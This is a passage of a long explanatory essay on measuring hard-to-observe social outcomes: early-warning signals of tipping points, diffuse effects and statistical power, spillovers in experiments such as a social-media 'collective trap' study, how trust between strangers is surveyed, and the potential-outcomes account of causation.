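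The warning signals can also move in the opposite direction. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Watson, 2019) describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall as the range of safe states narrows, because the pull back to the centre gets stronger. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no tipping point. A rise in variance therefore means little unless the observer already has a good idea of how the system works.

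### Warnings learned by machine

A neural network can learn patterns that variance and autocorrelation miss. Researchers usually train one on simulated systems, some of which tip, and then apply it to real data. O'Brien and colleagues tested such a model, EWSNet, on their lakes. With monthly data it detected 92% of approaching transitions but raised a false alarm in 80% of the other series. With yearly data the rates were 88% and 94%. A version trained on rescaled data had lower false-alarm rates, 23% with monthly data and 3% with yearly data, but it detected only 12% and 8% of the transitions.

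Suppose that 5 lakes in 100 are approaching a tipping point. On the monthly figures, the first version would give about 5 correct alarms and 76 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 18 would be right. The yearly version would be useless, because it gave alarms slightly more often for safe lakes than for those approaching a tipping point. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that EWSNet may still be useful where a missed collapse is worse than an unnecessary intervention. But with false-alarm rates this high, a manager could intervene every time and save the cost of monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues did not tune the model to each lake, which may explain part of its poor performance.

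Newer models do better. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) presents TipPFN, a model that can use earlier episodes from the same system to judge the current one. The paper does not report false-alarm rates. It reports AUROC, the chance that a system about to tip gets a higher risk score than one that is not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column below is a rough conversion that assumes the risk scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

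| Method | AUROC, averaged over 15 test systems | Approximate false-alarm rate if it detects 90% of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| TipPFN with two earlier episodes | 0.859 | 40% |
| TipPFN with none | 0.678 | 75% |
| An earlier deep-learning model | 0.613 | 80% |
| Rising variance | 0.572 | 85% |

Most of the 15 systems were simulations. On recordings of epileptic seizures, TipPFN scored 0.816 with two earlier episodes and 0.674 with none. On laboratory populations of water fleas that died out, it scored 0.833 and 0.527. On a noisy physical experiment, it did no better than guessing, with or without earlier episodes.

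Much of the improvement therefore comes from examples of the same system, ideally including a collapse. A patient with epilepsy can supply such examples, but few democracies have broken down often enough to do so. Simulated episodes worked about as well as real ones for the water fleas, which suggests that a simulation of a society might stand in for the missing history, though someone would have to show that it was good enough. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, finds that deep-learning models remain prone to false alarms on systems unlike those in their training data.

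### Applying the method to societies

The most impressive social evidence is archaeological. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used yearly data on construction in the southwestern United States over eight centuries. The region went through five transformations in beliefs, social practices and architecture, and resilience had declined before four of them. The record also covers the long periods between transformations, which makes it less vulnerable to the prosecutor's fallacy than a collection of famous collapses, but five events in one region is a small sample.

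There is less evidence from modern politics. Chung, Chew and Lai (2016), in *Critical Transitions in Public Opinion*, report slowing down before a lasting shift in a party's popularity in American presidential elections from 1980 to 2012, a period with only nine elections. The evidence in *Regime change in a model for political opinion dynamics* (2026) comes only from a simulation, in which opinions fragment well before a new one takes over.

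By a rough calculation, detecting a rise in f for a slow social good could take more than a century of data. Suppose a country surveys trust once a year, and f rises from 0.5 in the first half of the record to 0.7 in the second. An estimate of f from n observations has a standard error of about √((1 − f²)/n). With 30 years in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2, as large as the rise. The record would have to cover about 250 years for the rise to be twice its standard error. More frequent surveys would help only to a limited extent, because trust that takes years to recover changes little from one month to the next. Even continuous measurement without error would still take about 150 years, and few countries keep the same institutions for that long.

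National politics may not suit the method. In *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) traced countries' paths through a large dataset of ratings of political systems. How long countries go without changing, and how much they then change, both vary so much that the averages appear to be infinite. If so, a long calm is weak evidence of stability, and the normal range of fluctuation is hard to establish. An early warning would be valuable, since Nord (2025) reports in *U-turns* that roughly 80% of democracies break down once a visible decline has set in.

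Banks and financial markets produce plenty of data, often by the second, but they react to forecasts. In a 2009 review, Scheffer and colleagues point out that traders who discover a predictable pattern profit from it until it disappears, and that some crashes follow unusual calm instead of rising volatility. Du Plessis and colleagues note that in financial systems, knowing that a tipping point is coming can cause damage long before it arrives. A regulator who published a warning about a bank might start a run on it, and the warning would then look correct even if the bank had been sound.

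### What complete records would settle

Much of this difficulty is practical. Better sensors, more cases in which nothing collapsed, and a better choice of variables would reduce the errors. AI could also lengthen the records, for example by coding centuries of court files and newspapers that nobody has had time to read. For goods that change slowly, this would probably help more than a better detector, if the institutions in the old files are similar enough to today's.

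Resilience is harder to measure than collapse because it concerns how a system would respond to shocks, including shocks that never come. Complete records of the past and future would give the date of every collapse, but two banks may have identical histories even though one would have failed in a panic that never happened. Observers can see how quickly each bank recovers from small disturbances, but they need a theory of how depositors behave to predict its response to a large one. A regulator can calculate whether a bank would survive if a fifth of its depositors left in a day, but records from quiet years do not show how many would leave in a panic.

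## Diffuseness: small effects spread over many people

If cleaner air spares one city resident in a thousand a heart attack, people may never notice. Doctors still treat heart attacks every week, and they can't identify the people who would have had one without the cleaner air.

An effect can be diffuse in two ways. It may be too small in each person to stand out against ordinary variation, like the benefit of cleaner air. Or it may work through surroundings that people share, such as the norms of a school or the quality of public debate, so that it also reaches the people a researcher wanted to use for comparison. A larger sample solves the first problem but not the second.

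### The prevention paradox

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. If 1,000 people have a 10% risk of heart disease and 100,000 people have a 1% risk, the high-risk group will have 100 cases and the low-risk group 1,000. Reducing risk by a tenth in the low-risk group prevents 100 cases, as many as eliminating the risk in the high-risk group.

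For each person in the low-risk group, however, the risk falls only from 1% to 0.9%, so 999 in every 1,000 gain nothing. Rose called this the prevention paradox: a measure that does a lot for a population does little for each participant. (Some people use the same name for the preparedness paradox, in which people doubt a precaution because the disaster it averted never came.)

Rose's example was Down's syndrome. The risk is highest for mothers aged 40 and over, but they had only 13% of the affected babies, while mothers under 30 had half. *How many future dementia cases would be missed* (Walsh, Wallace and colleagues) found the same pattern for dementia over 29 years. Most cases occurred in people whose risk had looked normal, and most people at high risk never developed dementia.

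Small harms are as hard to see as small benefits. Heath (2006), in *Combating Disease Mongering*, recalls Rose's warning that a preventive treatment exposes everyone to its side effects for the sake of a few. If a pill prevented those 100 cases but made one user in 2,000 ill in some other way, 50 people would suffer and probably none of them would know why. Heath adds that a doctor treating a sick patient can see whether the treatment works. When a patient on a preventive drug stays well, the doctor can't tell whether the drug prevented the disease or the patient would never have had it, so only counts from large groups can show whether the drug works.

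### How many people it takes

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. Suppose they randomly divide people into two groups of N, and individual results vary with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/N), which is roughly the gap that chance alone tends to produce.

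By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect δ were exactly that size, bad luck would push the estimate below the line half the time. To clear the line 80% of the time, the effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ√(2/N) and solving for N gives:

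N = 2 × (2.8 × σ/δ)²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people a study needs to detect it. The next table gives the numbers for an outcome whose standard deviation is ten times its mean.

| Change to detect, as a share of the mean | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% | 39,000 |
| 10% | 157,000 |
| 5% | 630,000 |
| 1% | 16 million |
| 0.1% | 1.6 billion |

Rare events vary this much. If a disease strikes 1% of people, its occurrence has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1, ten times its mean. Detecting a one-tenth reduction in that risk would take about 157,000 people in each group, more than the whole low-risk group in the example. Detecting the same proportional reduction among people at 10% risk would take about 14,000 in each group.

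Shopping is also this uneven, because most people buy nothing from a given store in a given fortnight and a few spend a lot. In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2013) analysed 25 online advertising experiments with large American retailers and financial firms, which had spent $2.8 million on the campaigns. Conditions for measuring an effect were about as good as they get, because people were randomly assigned to see the advertisements or not, each group had hundreds of thousands of people, and the researchers could link individuals to their purchases. In the median campaign, the standard deviation of sales was 9.83 times the mean.

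Lewis and Rao used median figures to describe a typical advertising campaign that cost 14 cents per person. Average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn a 25% return, the advertisements had to raise sales by 35 cents per person. The retailer would very probably detect some effect with a million people in each group, but would miss it 74% of the time with 100,000.

Finding out whether the advertisements were worth the money is harder still. The median confidence interval for the return was about 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that seemed to break even might have lost half its cost or made a 50% profit. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), Lewis and Rao concluded that an informative experiment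 can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

Comparing people who happened to see the advertisements with people who did not, without an experiment, would be less reliable. Advertisers aim at likely buyers, so the two groups are likely to differ from the start. In the typical campaign, the advertisements explain about five millionths of the variation in sales, so even a tiny unmeasured difference between the groups would outweigh the effect.

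These numbers come from large, established firms, and Lewis and Rao caution that small firms and new products may differ. Many social measures also vary much less than sales. If 30% of people say they trust strangers, detecting a rise to 31% takes about 33,000 people in each group. That is far more than most national surveys interview, but a government could afford it. The experiments that spent more per person tended to be more precise, so a city with a fixed budget may learn more by giving a few children intensive reading lessons than by giving many children a little help. But it would then know the effect of intensive lessons, which it may not be able to afford for every child.

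### When the comparison group is affected too

A cause can also escape notice because everyone is exposed to it. Rose observed that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic, since only susceptibility would differ between them. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* makes a similar point about dirty water. Comparing sick and healthy children within one village may show that boiling the water helps, but researchers need to compare villages with and without a clean supply to learn its effect.

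Random assignment does not solve this problem if treating some people affects others. Statisticians call this interference between subjects, and it breaks the usual assumption that each person has just one potential result with the treatment and one without. In a simple model, a person's outcome depends on their own treatment and on the share of other people who receive it:

outcome = base + a × (1 if treated, 0 if not) + b × (share treated)

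The treated and untreated groups live in the same place, so both receive the spillover effect, b × (share treated), which cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's average from the other's. The experiment therefore measures only a, the direct effect of treatment on the person treated, but treating everyone instead of no one changes the average outcome by a + b.

The gain measured in an experiment can differ greatly from the effect of helping everyone. Suppose 200 people compete for 100 jobs, and coaches help a random half of them. If 60 of the coached applicants and 40 of the others get jobs, the measured gain is 20 percentage points. But coaching everyone would not increase employment, because there would still be only 100 jobs, so b is −20.

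An experiment can also miss a benefit entirely if the benefit reaches both groups equally. If a city gives half its residents a newspaper subscription, and the paper's reporters get a corrupt contract cancelled, residents without a subscription save as much tax as those with one, so the experiment finds no difference between them. Norms pose the same problem, because pupils learn what is normal from the whole school, including classmates in the other half of an experiment.

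### Social media as a collective trap

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found a way to ask about individual and shared effects separately. They asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer would draw an offer, and a student chosen for the study would receive it only if it was at least as high as the price the student had named. This gave students a reason to answer honestly, because overstating their price could only make them miss an offer worth taking.

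The students first priced quitting alone, then quitting when the researchers had asked the other participants at their university to quit too. Finally, they chose between leaving things as they were and switching off the accounts of every participant, including their own. The team's later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), gives these averages:

| What the students priced | TikTok | Instagram |
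|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Quitting when others are asked to quit too | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Everyone quitting, according to users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone quitting, according to users and non-users together | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

When asked about quitting alone, the average user valued four weeks of TikTok at $55. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off, by their own valuation, if everyone on campus had quit. A researcher who asked only about quitting alone would miss this. Bursztyn and colleagues call it a product market trap, in which people use something they wish did not exist because being the only one without it is worse. Hostility to technology alone does not explain the result, since only 5% of the students said they would prefer a world without navigation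 apps.

The study provides better evidence that the trap exists than of its size. The students put a price on a shutdown they had not tried. Bursztyn and colleagues told them it would go ahead only if two thirds of the students at their university signed up, and those asked about Instagram estimated the chance of that at 45% on average. Only about half the users agreed to take part, and the Instagram results in the team's 2023 working paper included just 25 non-users. The study's two measures also differ on which platform is worse. By willingness to pay, more TikTok users were in the trap, but when the researchers asked users whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, compared with 33% of TikTok users.

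If social media affects people partly through their friends' use of it, experiments in which individuals cut back can miss much of its effect. In *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, Dolan (2026) reports on four experiments that asked young adults to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve. Most exceeded the limit, which might explain the result, but even those who kept to it still had friends who were online as much as before. The experiments are good evidence that asking individuals to cut back does little, but they don't show what would happen if everyone cut back together.

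### Randomizing whole communities

To measure a + b, researchers can randomly assign whole schools, villages or towns, so that everyone in a treated community is exposed to both the treatment and its effects on other people. If they also vary the share of people treated across communities, and choose those people at random within each one, they can estimate a and b separately.

The price is a much larger study. Pupils at the same school resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information than a pupil from somewhere new. If a share ρ of the variation lies between communities, and each community has m people, the study needs more people by a factor of:

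1 + (m − 1) × ρ

To detect an improvement in pupils' wellbeing of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,600 pupils in each group if they could assign pupils individually. If they assigned whole schools of 1,000 pupils, a ρ of only 0.02 would multiply the required sample by 21, to about 33,000 pupils, or 33 schools, in each group. Larger schools would hardly help, because the study would need 32 schools in each group even with an unlimited number of pupils per school.

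Recruiting even one community can be difficult. Bursztyn and colleagues tried to run an in-person version of their study at the University of Chicago and got 11 usable responses. The communities also have to be separate enough that treating one does not affect the others. Children have friends at other schools, for example, and national news reaches every town. Researchers can reduce this spillover by using larger units, such as regions, but then they have fewer units to compare.

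Researchers can also study changes that communities make themselves. *Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026) studied a community-led policy of delaying children's first smartphones. This is a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researcher did not randomly assign who would be affected. It costs far less than recruiting dozens of towns, but communities that agree to delay smartphones may differ from others in ways that also affect their children.

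A national law leaves even less to compare. *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (Manga, 2026) reports that more than 300,000 young people will take part in research on Britain's planned ban for under-16s. That is enough to detect a very small change in mental health. Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children's mental health* (2026) describes plans to use two decades of data, which will help show whether any change departs from the earlier trend. But something else may change in the same year, such as schools' rules on phones. Seventeen-year-olds would also be an imperfect comparison group, because the ban would remove some of their younger friends and siblings from the platforms.

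### What AI changes

AI can help a good deal in measuring small individual effects, because it makes data cheaper to collect and can reduce the noise. If a model uses people's histories to predict a share R² of the variation in an outcome, researchers can subtract the prediction and study what is left, which requires only (1 − R²) times as many people. A model that explained 90% of the variation in sales would cut the number of people needed in each group from 16 million to 1.6 million.

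Few outcomes are that predictable. Lewis and Rao already adjusted for past sales and other information where they had it. Marmot describes a study of British civil servants in which age, smoking and job level explained only 7% of the individual variation in deaths from lung cancer, although 95% of those deaths were among smokers. A model that accurate would reduce the required sample by only 7%. Better data about each person should raise the figure, but Vineis (2025) notes in *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* that long efforts to make screening tests more accurate by adding biological markers have had limited success. If much of the variation in who gets ill is due to luck, no model can predict that part.

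Better predictions of individual outcomes do not reveal b. A platform that used AI to test features on one user at a time would correctly learn that people value their accounts, but not that many of the same people wanted the whole campus off the platform. It could then make the accounts even harder to give up.

AI systems that advise people individually have a related limitation. Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026), in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, argue that such systems treat shared conditions as facts about each user. A chatbot may mention that alcohol is easy to buy in a drinker's neighbourhood and take this into account, but its advice does not make alcohol harder to buy there. This limitation comes more from how people use the chatbot than from AI itself. A town council could use the same model to plan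 a trial of shorter opening hours for shops that sell alcohol in some neighbourhoods but not others.

Such a trial is possible because a town has many neighbourhoods. If chatbots change how a whole country argues about politics, people who never use one will still hear speeches that chatbots helped write and live under governments that other people helped elect. Companies could release a new system region by region, leaving some places without it for a while, but online debate would soon spread its effects to those places.

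Lewis, Rao and Reiley, in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, separate the questions about advertising that researchers will be able to answer with better data from those they could not answer even with unlimited, perfectly detailed data. Public debate raises both kinds of question. AI could measure very precisely how a country's debate changed after chatbots arrived, but with only one country to study, it could not show how much of the change the chatbots caused.

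## Trust between strangers and the surveys that measure it

Trust between strangers, like the quality of public debate, is shared by everyone in a country. To work out what raises or lowers it, researchers first have to measure it, and for decades they have relied mainly on one survey question. The answers are related to outcomes governments care about, such as economic growth. In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) cite research in which a country with a trust score one standard deviation higher could expect growth more than half a standard deviation higher. But they also describe measurement as the great gap in this research, because it was unclear what the question measured.

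### Kinds of trust

Generalized trust is the belief that people in general are trustworthy, including strangers. A tourist who hands a phone to a passer-by to take a photograph is acting on it. Lending the phone to a sister relies on what social scientists call particular trust, which in this case comes from years of knowing her. Newton and Zmerli, in *Three forms of trust and their association*, distinguish both from political trust, which is trust in leaders and government institutions. They note that many writers consider generalized trust the most important kind for a large and mobile society, where people constantly deal with strangers.

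Whether the passer-by gives the phone back depends on their trustworthiness. A society can have trust without trustworthiness, or the reverse. Swindlers depend on trusting victims, and honest people who fear crime may distrust neighbours who are just as honest. Social capital is a broader term for the networks, norms and trust that help people cooperate.

### The standard question and its faults

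The standard survey question about trust between strangers asks respondents to choose between two statements, "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann formulated it in 1948, according to Lin and Gelfand in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* The American General Social Survey has used a version since the 1970s, and the World Values Survey since 1981.

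A person can agree with both statements. Someone who thinks that 99 strangers in 100 are honest may still lock the door, because the hundredth could empty the house. Their answer may depend more on how much there is to steal than on their view of other people.

Banerjee, Galizzi and Hortala-Vallve (2021), in *Trusting the Trust Game*, analysed a survey in which 1,052 British adults answered two versions of the trust question on a 0 to 10 scale. The average was 5.5 when the question mentioned being careful and 6.6 when it only asked how much they trusted most people. The two answers had a correlation of 0.58, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The versions differ in other ways too, so the mention of care may not explain the whole gap.

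The second fault is that "most people" can mean different groups to different respondents. Suppose half the respondents in each of two countries say that most people can be trusted. If those in the first country are thinking of strangers and those in the second of cousins and colleagues, the equal scores hide a large difference. Sociologists use the term "radius of trust" for how wide a circle of people respondents have in mind.

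Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?*, estimated the radius of trust in 51 countries. They compared answers to the standard question with answers to newer World Values Survey questions, which asked separately about trust in people close to the respondent and trust in outsiders. If the people who said yes to the standard question were mainly those who trusted outsiders, they probably had outsiders in mind. This was the case in 41 of the 51 countries, so the standard question seems to work fairly well. But the radius was wider in rich countries and much narrower in Confucian ones.

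After the researchers adjusted the scores for the radius of trust, South Korea fell 18 places and Thailand 17, according to a summary on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *How far does the radius of trust extend?* (2014). Welzel told The Local, in *Survey* (2011), that people in South Korea, Thailand and China trust those they know but not strangers. Sweden, Switzerland and Norway had the highest trust in the new ranking, and Turkey, Rwanda and Trinidad and Tobago the lowest.

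Researchers can also ask respondents whom they were thinking of. In *Assessing the validity of generalized trust questions*, half the sample answered the question about "most people" and the other half answered a version about people in their local area. Everyone then described in their own words who had come to mind.

### Checking the answers against behaviour

A survey answer costs nothing, so researchers have looked for behaviour that would test its validity. The usual tests measure different things.

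| What people do | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|
| Send money to a partner who may keep it | Trust, mixed with generosity and willingness to take risks |
| Return some of the money a partner sent | Trustworthiness |
| Put a price on a lost envelope that a stranger may or may not post | Belief in the honesty of passers-by |
| Contact the owner of a lost wallet | Honesty |

The first two come from the trust game, which three economists introduced in 1995. Glaeser and colleagues played a version of it with Harvard students who had filled in a survey a few weeks earlier. The students met in pairs and then separated. In each pair, the sender received $15 and could pass any part of it to the recipient. The experimenters doubled whatever the sender passed on, and the recipient decided how much to give back.

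Senders who had said that most people can be trusted sent 22 cents more than the others. The standard error was about $1.02, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from $1.78 less to $2.22 more. The amounts also varied little, because 71% of senders sent all $15. The result is therefore weak evidence that the survey question does not predict trusting behaviour, although economists have often cited it as showing this.

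The survey did predict how people behaved as recipients. An index of three trust questions correlated at 0.34 with the share of the money a person returned. Glaeser and colleagues suggested that the surveys might be a better guide to how trustworthy a society is than to how trusting its individual members are.

More specific questions predicted the amount sent better. Students who disagreed that "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more, and reports of past behaviour, such as lending money or leaving a door unlocked, were also predictive. With twelve attitude measures in the survey, one or two might have predicted the amount by chance, but chance would not easily explain why the questions about strangers did so only when the partners were strangers.

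### Belief, generosity and noise

Sending money is an imperfect test of trust because people send it for several reasons. The Harvard senders sent $12.41 on average and got back $12.30, an average loss of 11 cents. A sender who cared only about money and foresaw the loss would have kept the money. Those who sent everything must have expected to get back more than they did, or had another motive, such as kindness or reluctance to insult someone they had just met.

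*Understanding Trust*, by Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales, separates people's beliefs about others from their own motives. About 500 business students at the University of Chicago played a trust game with $50. They also predicted how much a recipient would return for each amount they might send, and were paid extra for accuracy. Answers to the standard survey question about trust correlated with these predictions, at least for large amounts, while the amount sent also depended on the sender's preferences.

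Students also predicted other people's behaviour from their own, so a student who would return a fair share expected others to do the same and was more likely to say that most people can be trusted. This could explain the Harvard result even if the question measures belief, as intended. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, found a similar mixture of motives among 7,236 people in six countries. The best predictor of how much people sent was how much they gave away in another game where they could expect nothing back.

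In larger samples, the question does predict the amount sent, but only slightly. Carlin, Love and Smith (2017), in *Measures of Interpersonal Trust*, found a correlation of 0.11 among 2,375 people in seven countries, and Banerjee and colleagues found 0.12 in Britain. A correlation of 0.12 means one measure accounts for about 1.4% (0.12²) of the variation in the other.

Random error explains some of this weakness. If reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is not random error, then:

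observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

If half the variation in both the survey answer and the game were random, a true correlation of 0.24 would appear as 0.12. For a true correlation of 0.6 to appear as 0.12, 80% of the variation in each would have to be random. It seems more likely that the two measure partly different things.

The game is also an imperfect measure of trust. Glaeser and colleagues also asked students to put a price on an envelope that contained $10 and was addressed to them, which an assistant would drop in a public place. Students who trusted passers-by to post it should have valued it more highly. The correlation between this value and the amount sent in the game was only 0.16, so results from the two behavioural tests of trust were only weakly related.

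The British answers to the standard question correlated much more strongly (0.50) with an index of trust in institutions. A general outlook on life may influence both, or some people may tend to choose high numbers for every question. Either would make the question less useful for distinguishing trust in strangers from trust in government.

A low correlation among individuals matters less for comparing countries, because averaging removes much of the random error. Carlin and colleagues combined 167 trust-game studies from 36 countries and found a significant correlation between a country's survey score and the amounts people sent. Johnson and Mislin had earlier found, in *How much should we trust the World Values Survey trust question?* (2012), that survey scores correlated with the amounts sent but not with the amounts returned, the reverse of the Harvard result. But averaging doesn't remove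 an error shared by a whole country, so it can't correct for a narrow radius of trust.

### Lost wallets

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes the largest field test of honesty. The researchers handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at public and private institutions in 355 cities in 40 countries and counted how many recipients contacted the owner. According to the University of Michigan, 40% did so when the wallet held no money and 51% when it held a small sum. When the researchers raised the sum to about $94 in three countries, the rate there reached 72%.

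A returned wallet is evidence of honesty, but it doesn't show whether anyone expected it back. The experiment can help researchers judge whether people's trust is justified. On average, the Chicago business students thought they had a 35% chance of getting back a wallet containing $1,000 that they had lost on the street. The experiment's 72% doesn't show that they were too pessimistic, because it involved smaller sums and people at work. As Scientific American points out, the experiment does not show what passers-by do with wallets they find on the street.

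Neither the public nor professional economists predicted that people would return wallets more often when they held more money. Beliefs about strangers can therefore be systematically wrong, and a survey could measure those beliefs perfectly without showing how honest strangers are. A government that wanted only a higher trust score could get it by persuading people to ignore fraud.

### The decline in the United States

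In the early 1970s, about 48% of Americans said that most people can be trusted. By 2022 the figure was below 30%, according to K-Dense's *The Long Decline of Interpersonal Trust in America, 1972–2022* (2026), an analysis of the General Social Survey. A survey of 1,000 to 2,000 people has a margin of error of two or three percentage points, so chance cannot explain the fall. In 2022, only about 10% of adults who had not finished high school gave the trusting answer, compared with 62% of those with a graduate degree. The overall decline is more surprising because Americans have become better educated since the 1970s.

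Finding out why trust fell is harder. In data up to 1994, Glaeser and colleagues estimated that Americans born before 1915 were about 21 percentage points more likely to give the trusting answer than those born after 1959. This suggests that less trusting generations replaced more trusting ones. But a person's age plus year of birth always equals the year of the survey, so a steady decline across generations can look the same as a combination of changes with age and changes over time. They had to assume that the year itself had no effect. More answers to the same question would not remove the need for such an assumption.

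The meaning of "most people" may also have changed. If respondents in 1972 pictured their neighbours and respondents in 2022 pictured strangers on the internet, the score could fall without anyone losing trust in either group. A follow-up question in 1972 asking whom respondents had in mind would have settled this.

### Surveys in the age of AI

In future surveys, an AI interviewer could follow up with every respondent, in their own language, by asking whom they had in mind and what they would trust those people to do. A language model could then sort the answers. This would help with both faults of the standard question. People might answer a machine differently from a human interviewer, so a survey agency would need to assign some respondents to each at random before comparing the results with older ones.

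Some researchers want language models to supply the answers too. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025) see promise in these synthetic respondents, and *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) argues that they could reduce costs and avoid the bias that arises when some people decline to take part. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, describes a study in *Nature* in which models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Bickley warns that this does not make simulated respondents a direct substitute for people.

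For trust, the simulations seem most useful for trying out new questions and much less useful for measuring a trend. A model can learn from past surveys how Americans answered in 2022, but if a wave of fraud made people more suspicious this spring, its estimate of the effect would be a guess until somebody surveyed them. Simulations may also be least accurate in the countries where the standard question works worst. Lin and Gelfand cite a 2023 study in which the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less closely ChatGPT's answers resembled those of its people. Newer models may do better, but checking this requires answers from real people in those countries.

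AI can contaminate surveys of real people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys with coherent, plausible answers and gets past checks designed to catch such programs. Real participants also use AI. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, examined how participants in their surveys used language models to write answers, and how this could make the answers more alike.

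A small share of false respondents could distort a trust score. If a share c of the answers come from programs that choose the trusting answer at rate q, and real people choose it at rate p, the survey reports:

measured trust = (1 − c) × p + c × q

Suppose 30% of people and 70% of programs give the trusting answer. Measured trust would be 32% if programs supplied 5% of the answers and 34% if they supplied 10%, so a growing share of answers from programs would look like a recovery of trust.

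Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI could cause trouble for survey research but argue that Westwood's articles overstate the case and confuse separate risks. One of the team works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it. They have a point, since the existence of a program that can fool a survey does not show how many respondents use one.

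Survey agencies can still limit contamination by selecting people by address and interviewing some of them in person. This costs more, but a national statistical office could afford it and could use the results to check cheaper online surveys. Algan (2018) urged these offices to include trust in their routine surveys and to add experiments on representative samples.

### Which kind of trust to count

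Better questions and larger experiments can reduce most of the errors in measuring trust, but Lin and Gelfand argue that the definition itself is the problem. In their view, generalized trust is a form of trust typical of Western societies, and countries with low scores may build trust through lasting commitments between people who know each other.

They tested this by combining five international datasets of surveys and experiments. Generalized trust was slightly higher in countries culturally similar to the United States, with a correlation of 0.16. It was more closely related to individualism and to the quality of institutions, both at 0.37. These correlations don't show that the measures are biased, because people may really trust strangers more where good courts make it safer to do so. Lin and Gelfand cite an experiment in which people trusted strangers more after experiencing institutions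 that deter corruption.

However, their argument about the definition does not depend on those correlations. In one town, anyone might be able to borrow money from relatives while nobody would lend to a stranger. In another, people might borrow easily from strangers but seldom from family. A record of every loan would show who relied on whom in each town, but not which town had more of the trust worth having. Researchers can avoid this choice by publishing separate figures for trust in strangers and trust in acquaintances. A government that combines the figures into one score, or rewards officials for raising only one, has to decide how much each kind of trust is worth.

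## Counterfactuality: comparing the world with one that never happened

Suppose a country makes its courts cheaper to use, and trust between strangers rises over the next ten years. The benefit of the reform is the difference between the level of trust at the end of that period and the level there would have been without the reform, but nobody can survey a version of the country that never had it.

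Experiments solve part of this problem. They can measure average effects very well, but they often can't show who gained and who lost, and nobody can run one on a single country.

### Two possible outcomes, one of them visible

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the standard account of the problem, which builds on work by the statistician Donald Rubin. Each unit u, which may be a person, a school or a country, has two potential outcomes. Yₜ(u) is what happens to it with the treatment and Y꜀(u) is what happens without it. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference:

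effect on u = Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u)

Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe the same unit's outcome under two alternative treatments. *Problem of causal inference* gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who would live for four more years with the standard treatment but only one after a new operation. If she has the standard treatment, her doctors will see that she lives for four years, but they will never learn that the operation would have shortened her life by three years.

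The definition also makes every effect relative to an alternative. A historian who asks what a constitution achieved has to decide whether to compare it with the previous constitution, a rejected draft or no constitution, and the answer may differ for each.

Holland described two ways around the problem. The first is to assume that a unit behaves the same way at different times, or that two units behave alike. People do this when they conclude that flicking a switch turned on the light. They assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light has been flickering by itself. The assumption is much less reasonable for a child who has spent a year on a new arithmetic course, since the child can't then take the old course without knowing what the new one taught.

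The second way is to give up on individual effects and estimate the average effect over many units.

### What a lottery recovers

Suppose reading lessons add 5 points to every child's test score. Without lessons, the children whose parents sign them up would average 58 points and the others 50. The enrolled children will then average 63, so a simple comparison makes the lessons look worth 13 points. In general, if the treatment has the same effect on everyone:

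observed difference = effect + (what the treated would have averaged without treatment − what the untreated averaged)

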